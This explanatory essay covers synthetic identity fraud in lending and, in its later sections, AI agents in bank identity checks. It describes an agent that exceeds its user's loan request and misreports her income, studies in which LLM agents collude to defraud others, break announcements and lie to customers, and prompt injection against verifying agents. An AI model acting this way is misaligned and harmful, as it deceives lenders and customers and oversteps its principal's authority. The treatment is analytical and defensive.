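Low first limits are one way of collecting dues, and they can also reduce losses from cheating. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, explain that a cautious start can lead people who will eventually cheat to do so while little is at stake. But these people will wait if the stakes are about to rise quickly.

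In Hua and Watson's model, one side chooses the stakes in each period and the other cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both sides in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal ends the relationship, and the betrayer's gain and the other side's loss are also proportional to the stakes. Only the potential betrayer knows how tempting betrayal is. "Good" types gain more from cooperating forever at full stakes than from betraying once, while all other types eventually betray. In the equilibrium they derive, the stakes start low and rise gradually to their maximum.

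*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) found a similar pattern between partners who set the stakes jointly. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* adds that good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first. Hua and Watson also cite some laboratory support from a 2019 experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in which people who could choose the stakes of a two-round game started small and used this to achieve cooperation.

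Bad types betray early in these models because they are impatient, but a criminal with many fabricated identities can be patient. Suppose a credit limit rises by $100 a month and a fabricated borrower values money next month 1% less than money today. Waiting from month *n* to month *n* + 1 is more profitable as long as 0.99 × (*n* + 1)/*n* is above 1, which is true until month 99, when the limit is $9,900. The slow start postpones the loss for eight years without reducing it much, so the lender also needs something that makes waiting risky.

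### Earning trust in order to betray it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled how people decide whether to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain. Because only actions can demonstrate reliability, people benefit from building a reputation by being reliable and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. In Sobel's loan model, as Hua and Watson summarise it, one player sets the size of each loan and the other, who may be a friend or an enemy, decides whether to invest or default, with the loans growing gradually.

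In consumer credit, a bust-out is when a borrower builds a good repayment record, then borrows to the limit and disappears. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) warns that synthetic borrowers can look like normal customers for months and sometimes years. It cites an estimate by the credit bureau TransUnion that lenders write off fewer than 30% of likely synthetic accounts, and infers that the rest are behaving normally for now. Some of those accounts may belong to real people whom TransUnion wrongly suspected.

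Punctual repayment is poor evidence that a borrower is real. In an invented example, genuine borrowers pay on time in 97% of months and fabricated ones in 99%, because the fraudsters behind them want to avoid suspicion. Then 69% of genuine borrowers and 89% of fabricated ones will have a perfect first year. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a perfect year makes fabrication slightly *more* likely. A lender that raises limits on punctuality alone therefore has little reason to think it is favouring genuine borrowers over fabricated ones.

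According to *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, if a large share of borrowers are bad, reputation is too weak at first to limit risk-taking by borrowers with short records. *Monitoring and Reputation* predicts that borrowers will typically earn their first reputation by repaying a bank that monitors them. Both papers are about real borrowers who choose how much risk to take. A fraudster using an invented identity has even less reason to care about its reputation after the bust-out.

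### Synthetic borrowers in court

The largest of the documented cases involved more than 7,000 false identities and tens of thousands of credit cards. The Justice Department's *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Sentenced* reports over $200 million in confirmed losses and an 80-month sentence for the leader.

That is roughly $29,000 per identity. A single account whose limit rose by $100 a month would take almost 24 years to reach that amount. But each identity had several cards on average, and a slow schedule at one lender doesn't limit the credit other lenders extend. A borrower with ten such accounts gains $1,000 of credit a month.

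Smaller cases have brought longer sentences. In September 2022 a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced a man to 94 months in prison for his part in a ring that built synthetic identities from stolen Social Security numbers, some of them children's. He had pleaded guilty, and the judge ordered him to repay $1,908,481, according to ICE's *HSI investigates synthetic identities scheme that defrauded banks nearly $2M* (2022). In 2020 the same judge sentenced another man to 259 months for a $3.3 million card, loan and property fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Northridge Man Sentenced to More Than 21 Years in Federal Prison* (2020) describes the identities in that case as stolen, mainly from children, so some of the fraud may have been impersonation rather than the use of synthetic identities.

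Two further cases are accusations. Pogach's *A Case Involving Synthetic Identity Fraud* describes charges in New York against eleven people over about $3 million in card debts. In August 2026 a grand jury in Rochester, New York, indicted a father and son over about 1,072 card applications and losses of $2.26 million, according to the IRS's *Federal grand jury indicts Pittsford father and son* (2026). Those losses average about $2,100 per application, including any that lenders refused.

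The indictment covers about 2012 to July 2024. Lenders may have closed individual accounts much sooner, but if the charges are true, the people behind those accounts kept operating for about twelve years.

Official papers also give broader figures, mostly from private firms. The Federal Reserve published an average loss of $15,000 per synthetic borrower, which is a consultancy's estimate for 2016. TransUnion's *What is synthetic identity fraud* puts US lenders' exposure at $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, which is the amount they could lose on suspected accounts, not the amount they have lost. Like the totals discussed earlier, this figure depends on which borrowers are counted as synthetic.

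### Where the 85–95% figure comes from

The often-repeated claim that fraud models miss 85% to 95% of synthetic identities does not apply to the models banks use now.

The figure reached a wide audience through the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (July 2019), which attributes it to a report by the vendor ID Analytics. The paper dates that report to 2019, though the link it gives suggests November 2018. ID Analytics was also selling a product to address synthetic fraud, as Help Net Security's *ID Analytics introduces solution to address multifaceted synthetic fraud challenges* shows.

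The original claim covered only applicants whom ID Analytics had identified as synthetic. "Traditional fraud models", such as those for ordinary identity theft, had failed to flag 85% to 95% of them as high risk. A model designed to detect the misuse of a real person's identity could easily miss an applicant whose identity doesn't belong to a real person.

Later accounts omitted the figure's qualifications. The vendor Socure credited it to the Federal Reserve and applied it to "standard fraud models". PYMNTS's *The Fraud That 85 Percent Of Fraud Detection Systems Miss* reported that synthetic identities were getting past "risk detection systems" in general, and its headline presented a share of applicants as a share of systems.

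Even in its original form, the figure isn't a false acceptance rate, because a lender may still refuse an unflagged applicant on credit grounds. It also depends on ID Analytics having correctly identified synthetic applicants. Suppose it picked out 1,000 applicants and a traditional model flagged 100 of them, all truly synthetic. The model would seem to have missed 90%. But if 800 of the 1,000 were genuine people with short credit files, the model missed only 100 of 200 synthetic applicants, or 50%. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out any synthetic applicants whom both methods missed.

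The figure, from about 2018, is a useful warning against relying on identity-theft models to find invented people, but lenders can't use it to estimate how many they are missing in 2026.

### A limit that rises by $100 a month

A lender can work out what monitoring adds to a slowly rising credit limit by first calculating the loss without monitoring. Suppose the limit starts at $100 and rises by $100 each month. A fabricated borrower repays everything until month *n*, then borrows the full limit and disappears. If the lender never discovers fabricated accounts, it loses $100*n*, which is $1,200 after a year, $6,000 after five, and more if the borrower waits longer. Capping the limit would stop the loss from growing, but a patient borrower would still reach the cap.

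Now let the lender have a 10% chance each month of discovering the account and closing it before any loss. The borrower gets to the end of month *n* with probability 0.9ⁿ, so

expected loss = $100 × *n* × 0.9ⁿ

| Month of bust-out | Limit | Chance of no discovery | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 90% | $90 |
| 3 | $300 | 73% | $219 |
| 6 | $600 | 53% | $319 |
| 9 | $900 | 39% | $349 |
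| 12 | $1,200 | 28% | $339 |
| 24 | $2,400 | 8% | $191 |

The expected loss peaks at about $349 in months 9 and 10. Waiting from month *n* to the next multiplies the limit by (*n* + 1)/*n* and the chance of escaping discovery by 0.9. These effects cancel out at month 9, and after that the second outweighs the first. The risk of discovery discourages waiting, as impatience does in Watson's models. If the monthly chance of discovery halves to 5%, the peak roughly doubles to $717, and at 1% it reaches about $3,660.

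Credit limits that grow by a percentage are more dangerous than limits that grow by a fixed amount. If a lender has a 10% chance of discovering a fraud each month, its expected loss keeps rising when the limit grows by more than about 11% a month. A lender that doubles a good customer's limit every six months is raising it by about 12% a month, so its expected loss rises despite the monitoring.

With a loss of $349 per fabricated borrower, a lender could also afford to accept people it would otherwise turn away. In the earlier lending example, 585 applicants failed the first check and 90 of them were fabricated, a share far above the threshold for a $5,000 loan. To break even on such loans, the lender would have needed $909 from each genuine borrower. With the rising limit, it needs about $63. If genuine borrowers used their whole limits and the lender earned 1% a month on that borrowing,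 it would reach $63 by the end of month 11. In practice it would take longer, because many wouldn't use the whole limit and running an account costs money.

Two of the assumptions favor the lender. The first is that the borrower owes nothing when the lender closes the account. If the borrower always owes the full limit, discovery comes too late to prevent the loss. The expected loss can then approach $1,000, but it is still bounded because the lender discovers the account after ten months on average.

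The other assumption, that every fabricated borrower faces the same 10% chance of being caught each month, matters more. Suppose four in five face a 12.5% chance and the fifth behaves so normally that monitoring never detects it. The average in the first month is still 10%, but if they all wait five years, the expected loss is about $1,200 per borrower and rises by $20 a month. Raising limits slowly therefore protects a lender only if it also monitors accounts and can detect even the borrowers who hide best.

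### What to monitor

The Federal Reserve's guidance includes links between accounts among its main warning signs. For example, several applications may share a device, internet address, home address or Social Security number, or people with different surnames who live in different cities may be authorised users of the same card. For deposit accounts, FinCEN's alert on deepfakes also lists rapid transactions on a new account as a warning sign. Someone who uses an account to pay rent and buy food has little reason to move money out as soon as it arrives.

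Links between accounts are valuable because one discovery can expose a whole group. Ten unconnected accounts with the rising limit would cost the lender up to $3,490 on average. If discovering any one of them leads the lender to the other nine, the group survives only if all ten escape notice, and the chance of that in the first month is only 35%. The group's best plan is then to take the money immediately, for an expected total of about $349, the same as for a single account.

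The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* warns that criminals can use generative AI to make a fabricated customer's spending look ordinary. This weakens any signal from one account's behaviour. Links between accounts that share a phone or address should be somewhat more reliable, because attackers would have to pay for a separate phone and address for every identity to avoid them.

When a doubtful borrower makes a repayment, the lender should also wait for it to clear before making the credit available again, so that the borrower can't take more than the credit limit. The Federal Reserve gives an example in which a borrower with $20,000 of credit takes $40,000 because the lender restored the credit before a repayment had cleared.

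After a bust-out, the lender should work out whether the borrower ever existed. Recording the loss as fraud can help it find linked accounts. If it records the loss as an ordinary bad debt, credit bureaus delete the entry after seven years, according to the Federal Reserve, and criminals can try to use the same identity again.

None of these signs is proof on its own, since students share addresses and families share phones. A short credit history is no more reliable, and the Federal Reserve warns that using it alone could also shut out people who were recently poor or in prison.

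### Customers frozen by mistake

Monitoring can miss fabricated accounts and freeze genuine ones, just as an identity check can wrongly accept or reject applicants, but these errors can happen every month. In the lending example, 9,405 genuine applicants and 10 fabricated ones passed the first check. If monitoring catches 10% of the remaining fabricated accounts each month and wrongly freezes 0.1% of the genuine ones, it freezes about nine genuine accounts and one fabricated one in the first month. Over a year, it freezes about 112 genuine accounts and seven fabricated ones, assuming no fabricated customer runs up the available credit and disappears first.

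A wrongful freeze can do more harm than a wrongful refusal, since the customer's wages may already be in the account. Rent and bill payments fail, and the customer may have no other way to buy food. In December 2022 the CFPB announced that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The filter screened for fraudulent deposits rather than fabricated identities, but a freeze has the same effect on the customer in either case.

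Customers often find it hard to learn why a bank has acted against their account. US banks are not allowed to reveal that they have reported a customer's activity as suspicious, and many give no reason at all to avoid revealing it by accident. But a US lender that closes one borrower's credit account or cuts its limit must generally give that person the same notice and reasons as a refused applicant, unless the borrower was behind on payments. Declining a single purchase doesn't normally trigger this requirement.

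A US customer can complain to the CFPB, and a British one can take an unresolved complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay compensation. Both routes are slow for someone with rent due within days. The bank can help more by blocking only large outgoing transfers while it investigates, having an employee review every freeze within a day or two, and lifting the freeze at once if the customer supplies strong evidence such as a passport chip.

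### What small limits cost people with no credit history

If the credit limit rises by $100 a month, a genuine newcomer waits more than four years for $5,000 of credit. Somebody who needs $1,200 for a car repair in the third month has a limit of $300 and must find $900 elsewhere. If the only other lender charges 80 percentage points more a year, borrowing the $900 for a year costs an extra $720.

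Whether this is fair depends on what the applicant would otherwise have received. A $100 limit is an improvement for somebody who failed the first check and would have been turned away, but it is a heavy penalty, with little justification, for somebody who passed and would have received $5,000. If the lender applied the rising limit to all 9,415 people who passed, its losses to the ten fabricated borrowers would fall from $50,000 to at most about $3,490. That saves about $5 per genuine borrower, and the man with the broken car alone would lose as much as the policy saves on 145 people.

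An upfront fee or deposit could spare applicants years of low limits. Friedman and Resnick conclude that making newcomers pay established players directly is more efficient than a slow start, because a payment only moves money, while low stakes waste opportunities that would have benefited both sides. But fees work poorly when some people have much less money than others. In their example, a dollar matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a wealthy one, so a fee large enough to deter the wealthy keeps the poor out. A $500 deposit is a minor expense for a criminal group with several hundred cards, but a new immigrant may not have it.

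Their preferred solution is an identifier that each person can get only once in each community, much like the personhood credentials described earlier. Until such identifiers are widely available, a lender can shorten the wait by raising the limit when a borrower provides new evidence, as well as when time passes. A borrower who gets a passport in the fourth month and passes the chip check has removed most of the doubt, so the lender has no reason to keep that person's limit at $400.

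## When software agents apply and software agents verify

So far the applicant has been a person holding a phone, or an impostor. People can now have the form filled in by a language-model agent, which is software that reads text, plans a task and operates other programs to complete it. Banks and lenders are also using similar agents for part of the verification.

### What banks' agents do, and what people still approve

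Most of the agents that banks described in 2026 prepare a file and leave the decision to an employee. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers banks a template for a "KYC screener". According to the company's *Agents for financial services*, the screener assembles files, reviews source documents and prepares difficult cases for a compliance team, and users approve its work before anyone acts on it.

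Goldman Sachs has planned a slightly more ambitious use of agents. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, explains in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that fixed rules already handle most of the work and that Claude would deal with the exceptions, such as an identity document close to its expiry date. The agents decide whether to ask for another document, or whether a client's spouse needs a separate check. These decisions are small, and the bank keeps people involved.

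At TD, a Canadian bank, an AI agent extracts and checks the information in a mortgage file, and a credit adjudicator then decides on the application (American Banker, *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*). Citi has used AI to cut the document review before one type of US account opening from 75 minutes to 15 (PYMNTS, *Citi AI Cuts Account Opening Times by 1 Hour*).

Better, an American mortgage lender, makes the boldest claims. It says its system's median decision takes two minutes and 24 seconds, according to WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026). deBanked's *Fintech Mortgage Lending Platform Integrates With ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the company as saying that loan officers can use the system through ChatGPT to underwrite loans "nearly instantly". It is unclear from these descriptions how much the language model decides and how much it passes to ordinary lending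 rules. PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* reports that Better's voice agent resolved 35.5% of borrowers' enquiries without a human in 2025, though answering enquiries is very different from approving loans.

In an Accenture survey that Banking Dive cites, 56% of bank executives expected broad use of agents in KYC, credit assessment and loan processing within three years, which suggests that agents aren't yet broadly used for these tasks. Patil, Bid and Basu (2026), in *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, also describe agent-run KYC as the "next phase", though they work for IBM, which has an interest in banks adopting it. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend taking all claims about adoption with "a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition of adoption.

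Human approval can also be a weak check. Argenti expects the same staff to handle five to ten times as many cases, so an employee who now spends 24 minutes on each file would have between 2.4 and 4.8 minutes. That may be enough if the agent has removed only the tedious work. But people tend to match faces less accurately after seeing a wrong verdict from a computer, and a reviewer with three minutes has little time to check the verdict independently.

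### One published design for a KYC agent

Kubam (2024), in *Agentic AI Microservice Framework for Deepfake and Document Fraud Detection*, describes a complete pipeline. (The journal header gives a 2024 acceptance date, but the references include a paper from 2025, and the framework appeared online in January 2026.)

Separate programs examine the applicant's face and document, then check the applicant's details against each other. A risk engine combines the results into a score. A controlling agent splits the work into tasks, chooses which detector to run, retries steps that fail and sends unclear cases to a person. Another agent enforces legal and company rules, and a log records each step for auditors.

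The evaluation used 20,000 genuine selfies, 10,000 photo and replay attacks, and 5,000 deepfakes. The main detector caught 91.3% of deepfakes, and 89.7% of its flags were correct. Kubam lists the false positive rate, the share of genuine selfies flagged as fake, among the measures but never reports it. If the test compared only deepfakes with genuine selfies, the rate works out from these percentages to about 2.6%. If the photo and replay attacks also counted as fakes, it would be about 7.9%.

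Even the lower figure would cause trouble at a lender where 1% of applicants are fabricated. Only about 26% of flagged applicants would be fabricated, compared with 89.7% in the test, because fakes made up a much larger share of the test than of the lender's applicants.

The document result is harder to interpret. The pipeline classified 96.1% of 60,000 documents correctly, but five in six were genuine, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 83.3%. The pipeline made 2,340 mistakes, and its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero, if all of them were rejected genuine documents, to 23.4%, if all were accepted forgeries. A bank can't choose a threshold or decide whether to buy the product without knowing roughly where in that range the rate falls.

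Kubam doesn't say where the data came from. The new design's clearest gains are in speed and reliability. The average check fell from 4.6 seconds to 2.7, and component failures fell from 12% to 7.8%. None of the tests had an applicant try to mislead the controlling agent, which is the main new risk in giving an agent this job.

### Applicants who send an agent

A verifying agent that receives an application from another agent could be dealing with any of these situations:

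| Who is behind the application | What the lender would find | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine person who authorised it | The identity is real and the request is within the agent's authority | Assess it like any other application |
| Somebody using a fabricated identity | The agent may work perfectly, but independent evidence doesn't support the identity | Ask for a further check or refuse |
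| A genuine person whose agent exceeded its authority | The identity is real, but the person didn't agree to this request or these details | Stop and ask the person |

Suppose a woman asks a software agent to find her a $2,000 loan. The agent applies for $5,000 because the larger loan has a lower interest rate, and it reports occasional overtime as regular income to get the application approved. Every identity check would pass, because she is who the form says she is. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems for banks*, describes the same problem inside a bank, where an agent pursuing its assigned goal takes an action nobody expected.

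The lender doesn't have to work out whether the agent "meant" to mislead it. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects. Roughly, a system deceives when its signals lead someone to believe something false and then act in a way that serves the system's objectives. By this definition the inflated income is deceptive regardless of intent, and the lender should correct the figure before deciding.

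### Why "is this a human?" is the wrong question

A liveness check would refuse the woman's agent even if the agent had followed her instructions exactly, and it might accept a real person whom a criminal had paid to sit in front of the camera. Checking whether an applicant is software therefore no longer separates legitimate applications from fraudulent ones.

Ordinary bot detection also struggles to tell legitimate agents from malicious ones. *The New Identity Challenge*, a report by Experian, which sells identity checks, says that both kinds fill in forms in milliseconds, without mouse movement or hesitation. It adds that existing controls often block legitimate agents.

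Suppose that 20% of genuine applicants and 60% of fabricated ones use a software agent. Agent use then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the chance of fabrication in the earlier lending example from 1% to 2.9%. That is still below the 3.8% threshold, so a lender would lose money by refusing every applicant that uses an agent. If the share of genuine applicants using agents rises to 60%, the ratio falls to 1 and the lender learns nothing from agent use.

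When a software agent applies for a loan, the lender has to identify the person who will owe the money and establish that this person agreed to the amount and terms. It should also know which company operates the agent, in case the software went wrong. KYC still applies to the customer, so the document, chip and face checks remain necessary, but they can take place when the person authorises the agent instead of every time the agent fills in a form.

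Experian seems too optimistic in calling deepfakes "transitional tools" that matter less between agents. Two agents may never show each other a face, but a criminal who uses a deepfake to pass the original identity check can give an agent valid authority.

### How a person can delegate authority to an agent

The simplest way to authorise an agent is to give it a password. The lender then can't distinguish the agent from its owner, and the agent can do anything the owner can. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) propose a safer method that builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service through another. It adds credentials that identify the agent and record what its user has allowed. For a loan, the process could work like this:

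1. The person proves their identity to an organisation the lender trusts, such as their existing bank.
2. The agent's operator gives the agent its own credential, with a private key, so that a lender can identify both the agent and the operator.
3. The person approves a signed delegation. It names the agent, sets an expiry date and describes the task, for example "apply for one loan of up to $5,000".
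4. The agent presents the delegation to the lender and signs a fresh challenge with its key, as a digital wallet does.
5. The lender checks the signatures, confirms that the person hasn't cancelled the delegation, and compares the request with its limits.
6. Before paying out, a careful lender asks the person to confirm the amount through a phone number or address that it has validated itself.

Some payment systems already have a narrower version of this. Citi's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* points to electronic mandates, such as India's UPI Autopay, and stand-in identifiers that let an agent direct a payment without seeing the account number.

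"Know your agent" schemes add supervision. Experian's version registers each agent, links it to a human or business, defines its permissions and monitors its behaviour. Lenders could consult a shared registry before dealing with an agent, and a trust score would change as the agent's record grew. The registry could be valuable, but the score would be as vulnerable to a bust-out as a credit record is.

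A valid delegation can still let an agent borrow more than the applicant intended. If the woman's delegation allows "a loan of up to $5,000" but doesn't limit the agent to one loan, the agent could borrow $5,000 from each of five lenders. Each request would be within the limit, but she would owe $25,000. Only a shared record of used delegations, or a delegation that names a single lender, would prevent this.

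### Experiments in which agents deceive agents

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, November 2025) simulated fraud on a social network. (This is a different team from the one that tested loan reviewers with edited statements.) Ten malicious agents tried to persuade 100 ordinary agents to send them money, in scenarios from 28 categories of online fraud. The researchers varied the model behind the malicious agents and measured how many of the 100 paid.

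The most successful model, DeepSeek-R1, defrauded 41% of them. When the researchers removed the private channel its agents used to coordinate, the share fell to 17%. Weaker models usually defrauded between 2% and 6%.

The share of victims who paid also depended on the model they ran on. Against the same attackers, it was 11% for a mid-sized model, 4% for a larger one from the same family, and 1% for DeepSeek-V3, the model the attackers used. A bank that uses a small model to talk to applicants in order to save money might therefore lose more to fraud.

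The smaller differences in this study are unreliable. The paper gives figures of 11%, 12% and 15% for what appears to be the same DeepSeek-V3 setup, so the fall from 15% to 10% after the researchers added warning labels could be chance. A monitoring agent that removed suspicious accounts had a larger effect, cutting the share from 15% to 3%. It caught about three-quarters of the malicious agents without removing any ordinary ones, but it relied on public behaviour across the whole network, which a single lender can't see.

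Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied whether agents do what they announce. Groups of five agents played six economic games for ten rounds. In one game, the "diner's dilemma", everybody splits the bill, so each diner is tempted to order something expensive. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted.

GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in that game but only 15.3% in a game that rewarded coordination. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the deviations already appeared in the private plan.

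Broken announcements didn't always hurt anyone. Groups of Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off. But a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round while the Claude agents earned 2.62, because it adjusted its choices to announcements they didn't keep. The gap was present in all ten rounds.

Shi and colleagues warn against using these rates as estimates for deployed systems. The variation between games is more useful to a lender than any of the rates. If a vendor shows that its agent was honest in one task, that is only weak evidence that the agent will be honest in another task with different incentives.

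*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) tested whether a company's AI service agent would lie to a customer. Its benchmark has 112 cases, covering refunds, insurance claims, debt collection and similar disputes. To separate lying from ignorance, the researchers began each case by asking the model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and they counted a lie only if it had answered correctly.

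The 18 models lied in about a quarter of these cases on average when they had a business incentive but no instruction to lie. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about half the time. The average rose to about 69% when the models were explicitly told to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation.

The customer was also an agent, and it could look up its own record and the company's policy. The researchers varied how much it trusted the company at the start. Against the 11 models that lied most, the customer caught 72% of lies when it started with low trust and 32% when it started with high trust, though it had the same tools in both cases. Part of this gap follows from the design, because the researchers built the customer to check less when it trusted more. But the design is realistic, and a lender could easily build the same weakness into a verifying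 agent by letting it skip checks for applicants who seem reliable.

That experiment reverses the roles in onboarding, where the applicant usually has more reason to lie. But it is directly relevant to refused applicants, because a lender's agent with a target for reducing complaints might misstate their right to reasons or to a review.

None of these experiments involved passports, liveness checks or real money, and their success rates depend on one agent persuading another. Persuasion cannot change whether a passport chip's signature is valid. The findings therefore apply most directly where a verifying agent has discretion, such as when it decides whether to believe an applicant who says the chip is broken. A lender can reduce the risk by limiting that discretion.

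### Claims of fully autonomous fraud

Experian claims that "a single agent can run an entire fraud supply chain at scale", from inventing an identity to passing verification, but gives no example. INTERPOL's figure for the profitability of AI-enhanced fraud doesn't support the claim either, because it doesn't separate autonomous fraud from other uses of AI.

The published accounts of the Amsterdam and Hong Kong cases describe people using AI to change pictures or faces, and none describes an agent that ran the whole fraud.

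This is only limited reassurance, because court cases lag behind the attacks and agents have improved a great deal since. A bank also can't reliably tell whether software completed a fraudulent form, so it might record an autonomous attack as an ordinary one. The claim is plausible but undocumented, and a lender shouldn't raise its estimate of *p* because of it.

A bank or lender should still reconsider the cost of an attempt, because an agent can lower it without running the whole fraud. In the earlier example of a $2,000 gain, cutting the cost of each attempt from $20 to $2 would raise the required detection rate from 99% to 99.9%.

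### Safeguards for a verifying agent

A verifying agent has to read whatever applicants send, and if it runs on a language model, it may follow text in a document as if it were an instruction from the bank. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent should treat everything an applicant submits as evidence, not as instructions, but simply telling the model to do so is a weak defence.

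Dividing the work is safer. One model reads the document and can return only fixed fields, such as a name, a date and an amount. It can't see customer records or approve anything. Ordinary code checks the format of each field and passes it to the part of the system that decides on the application, which never receives the original text. A forged payslip can still supply a false income, but it can't change the lending rules.

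To catch the false income, the agent has to check it through an independent channel. If it writes to the email address on the payslip, the forger may answer, possibly using another agent to pose as the employer. The verifying agent should instead get the employer's contact details from a public register. In American Banker's report on Goldman, the analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay makes a similar suggestion for accounting, where ordinary software can compare an amount Claude has extracted with the bank's own ledger.

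The lender also has to limit what the agent can do by itself. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) recommends deciding in advance how far to delegate, what an error would cost and who can intervene. Argenti argues that people are the easiest part of a bank to fool, and the studies of human reviewers partly support him. But an agent that falls for a trick can repeat the mistake for hours, whereas an employee may make it only once.

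Suppose a lender's software agent can approve up to 40 loans of $5,000 a day, and a new kind of fake identity gets past it every time. If staff notice after three days, the lender could lose $600,000. If the agent can approve only a $100 starting limit and a person has to approve anything larger, the lender could lose at most $12,000 in that time. The agent shouldn't be able to raise its own limits, change a threshold or override a failed signature check.

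Finally, the system should record the evidence, the result of each check, the rule it applied and the model version before anyone asks the model for an explanation. Some tools for this already exist. Anthropic lists restricted permissions and full tracing of an agent's actions among the features of its hosted agents.

The model's written explanation is not enough. Shi and colleagues caution that even a model's private plan may not reflect the process that produced its action. US credit rules require lenders to give the reasons they actually used, so an explanation that doesn't match the real cause could put a lender in breach. Staff can test an explanation by changing the stated factor and running the application again. If the decision stays the same, that factor probably wasn't the reason.

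### When many lenders use the same model

A second check adds little if the same fake can fool both, and this also applies to checks at different lenders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, includes correlated failures among similar systems.

Suppose 20 lenders each accept 10% of fabricated applications, and somebody sends the same fabricated application to all of them. On average two lenders will accept it, whether or not they share a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 accept it is practically zero. If they all use the same model with the same settings, and the result depends only on the application, there is a 10% chance that all 20 accept it and a 90% chance that none does.

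Attackers can also learn from each attempt, an advantage that the equal averages don't reflect. Once a fake passes at one of these lenders, attackers know it will probably pass at the other 19. With independent checks, they would have to start again at each lender.

Genuine applicants may suffer more. If each lender wrongly refuses 5% of them and the errors are independent, someone who applies to three lenders has about a 0.01% chance of being refused by all three. If the lenders share a model that always makes the same mistake, the chance is 5%, because applying to another of them doesn't help. Out of 100,000 genuine applicants, all three lenders would refuse 5,000 instead of about 12.

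Bandyopadhyay recommends that banks design their systems so that the underlying model is replaceable, mainly to protect against outages, price rises and changes in the model's behaviour. A replaceable model also lets a bank respond quickly when somebody discovers a weakness in the current one. But lenders' errors still won't be independent if they all switch to the same replacement, and even different models may share mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data.

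Combining models from several developers in one system also creates risk, as the Llama agent's losses among the Claude agents showed. Agents from different developers should therefore exchange fixed fields and signed evidence instead of promises in ordinary language. Lenders can also reduce their shared exposure by relying more on evidence that doesn't need a language model to assess it, such as a chip's signature or an issuer's record. A person rejected by the shared model should be able to use that evidence to get a new decision from an employee who hasn't seen the model's decision.
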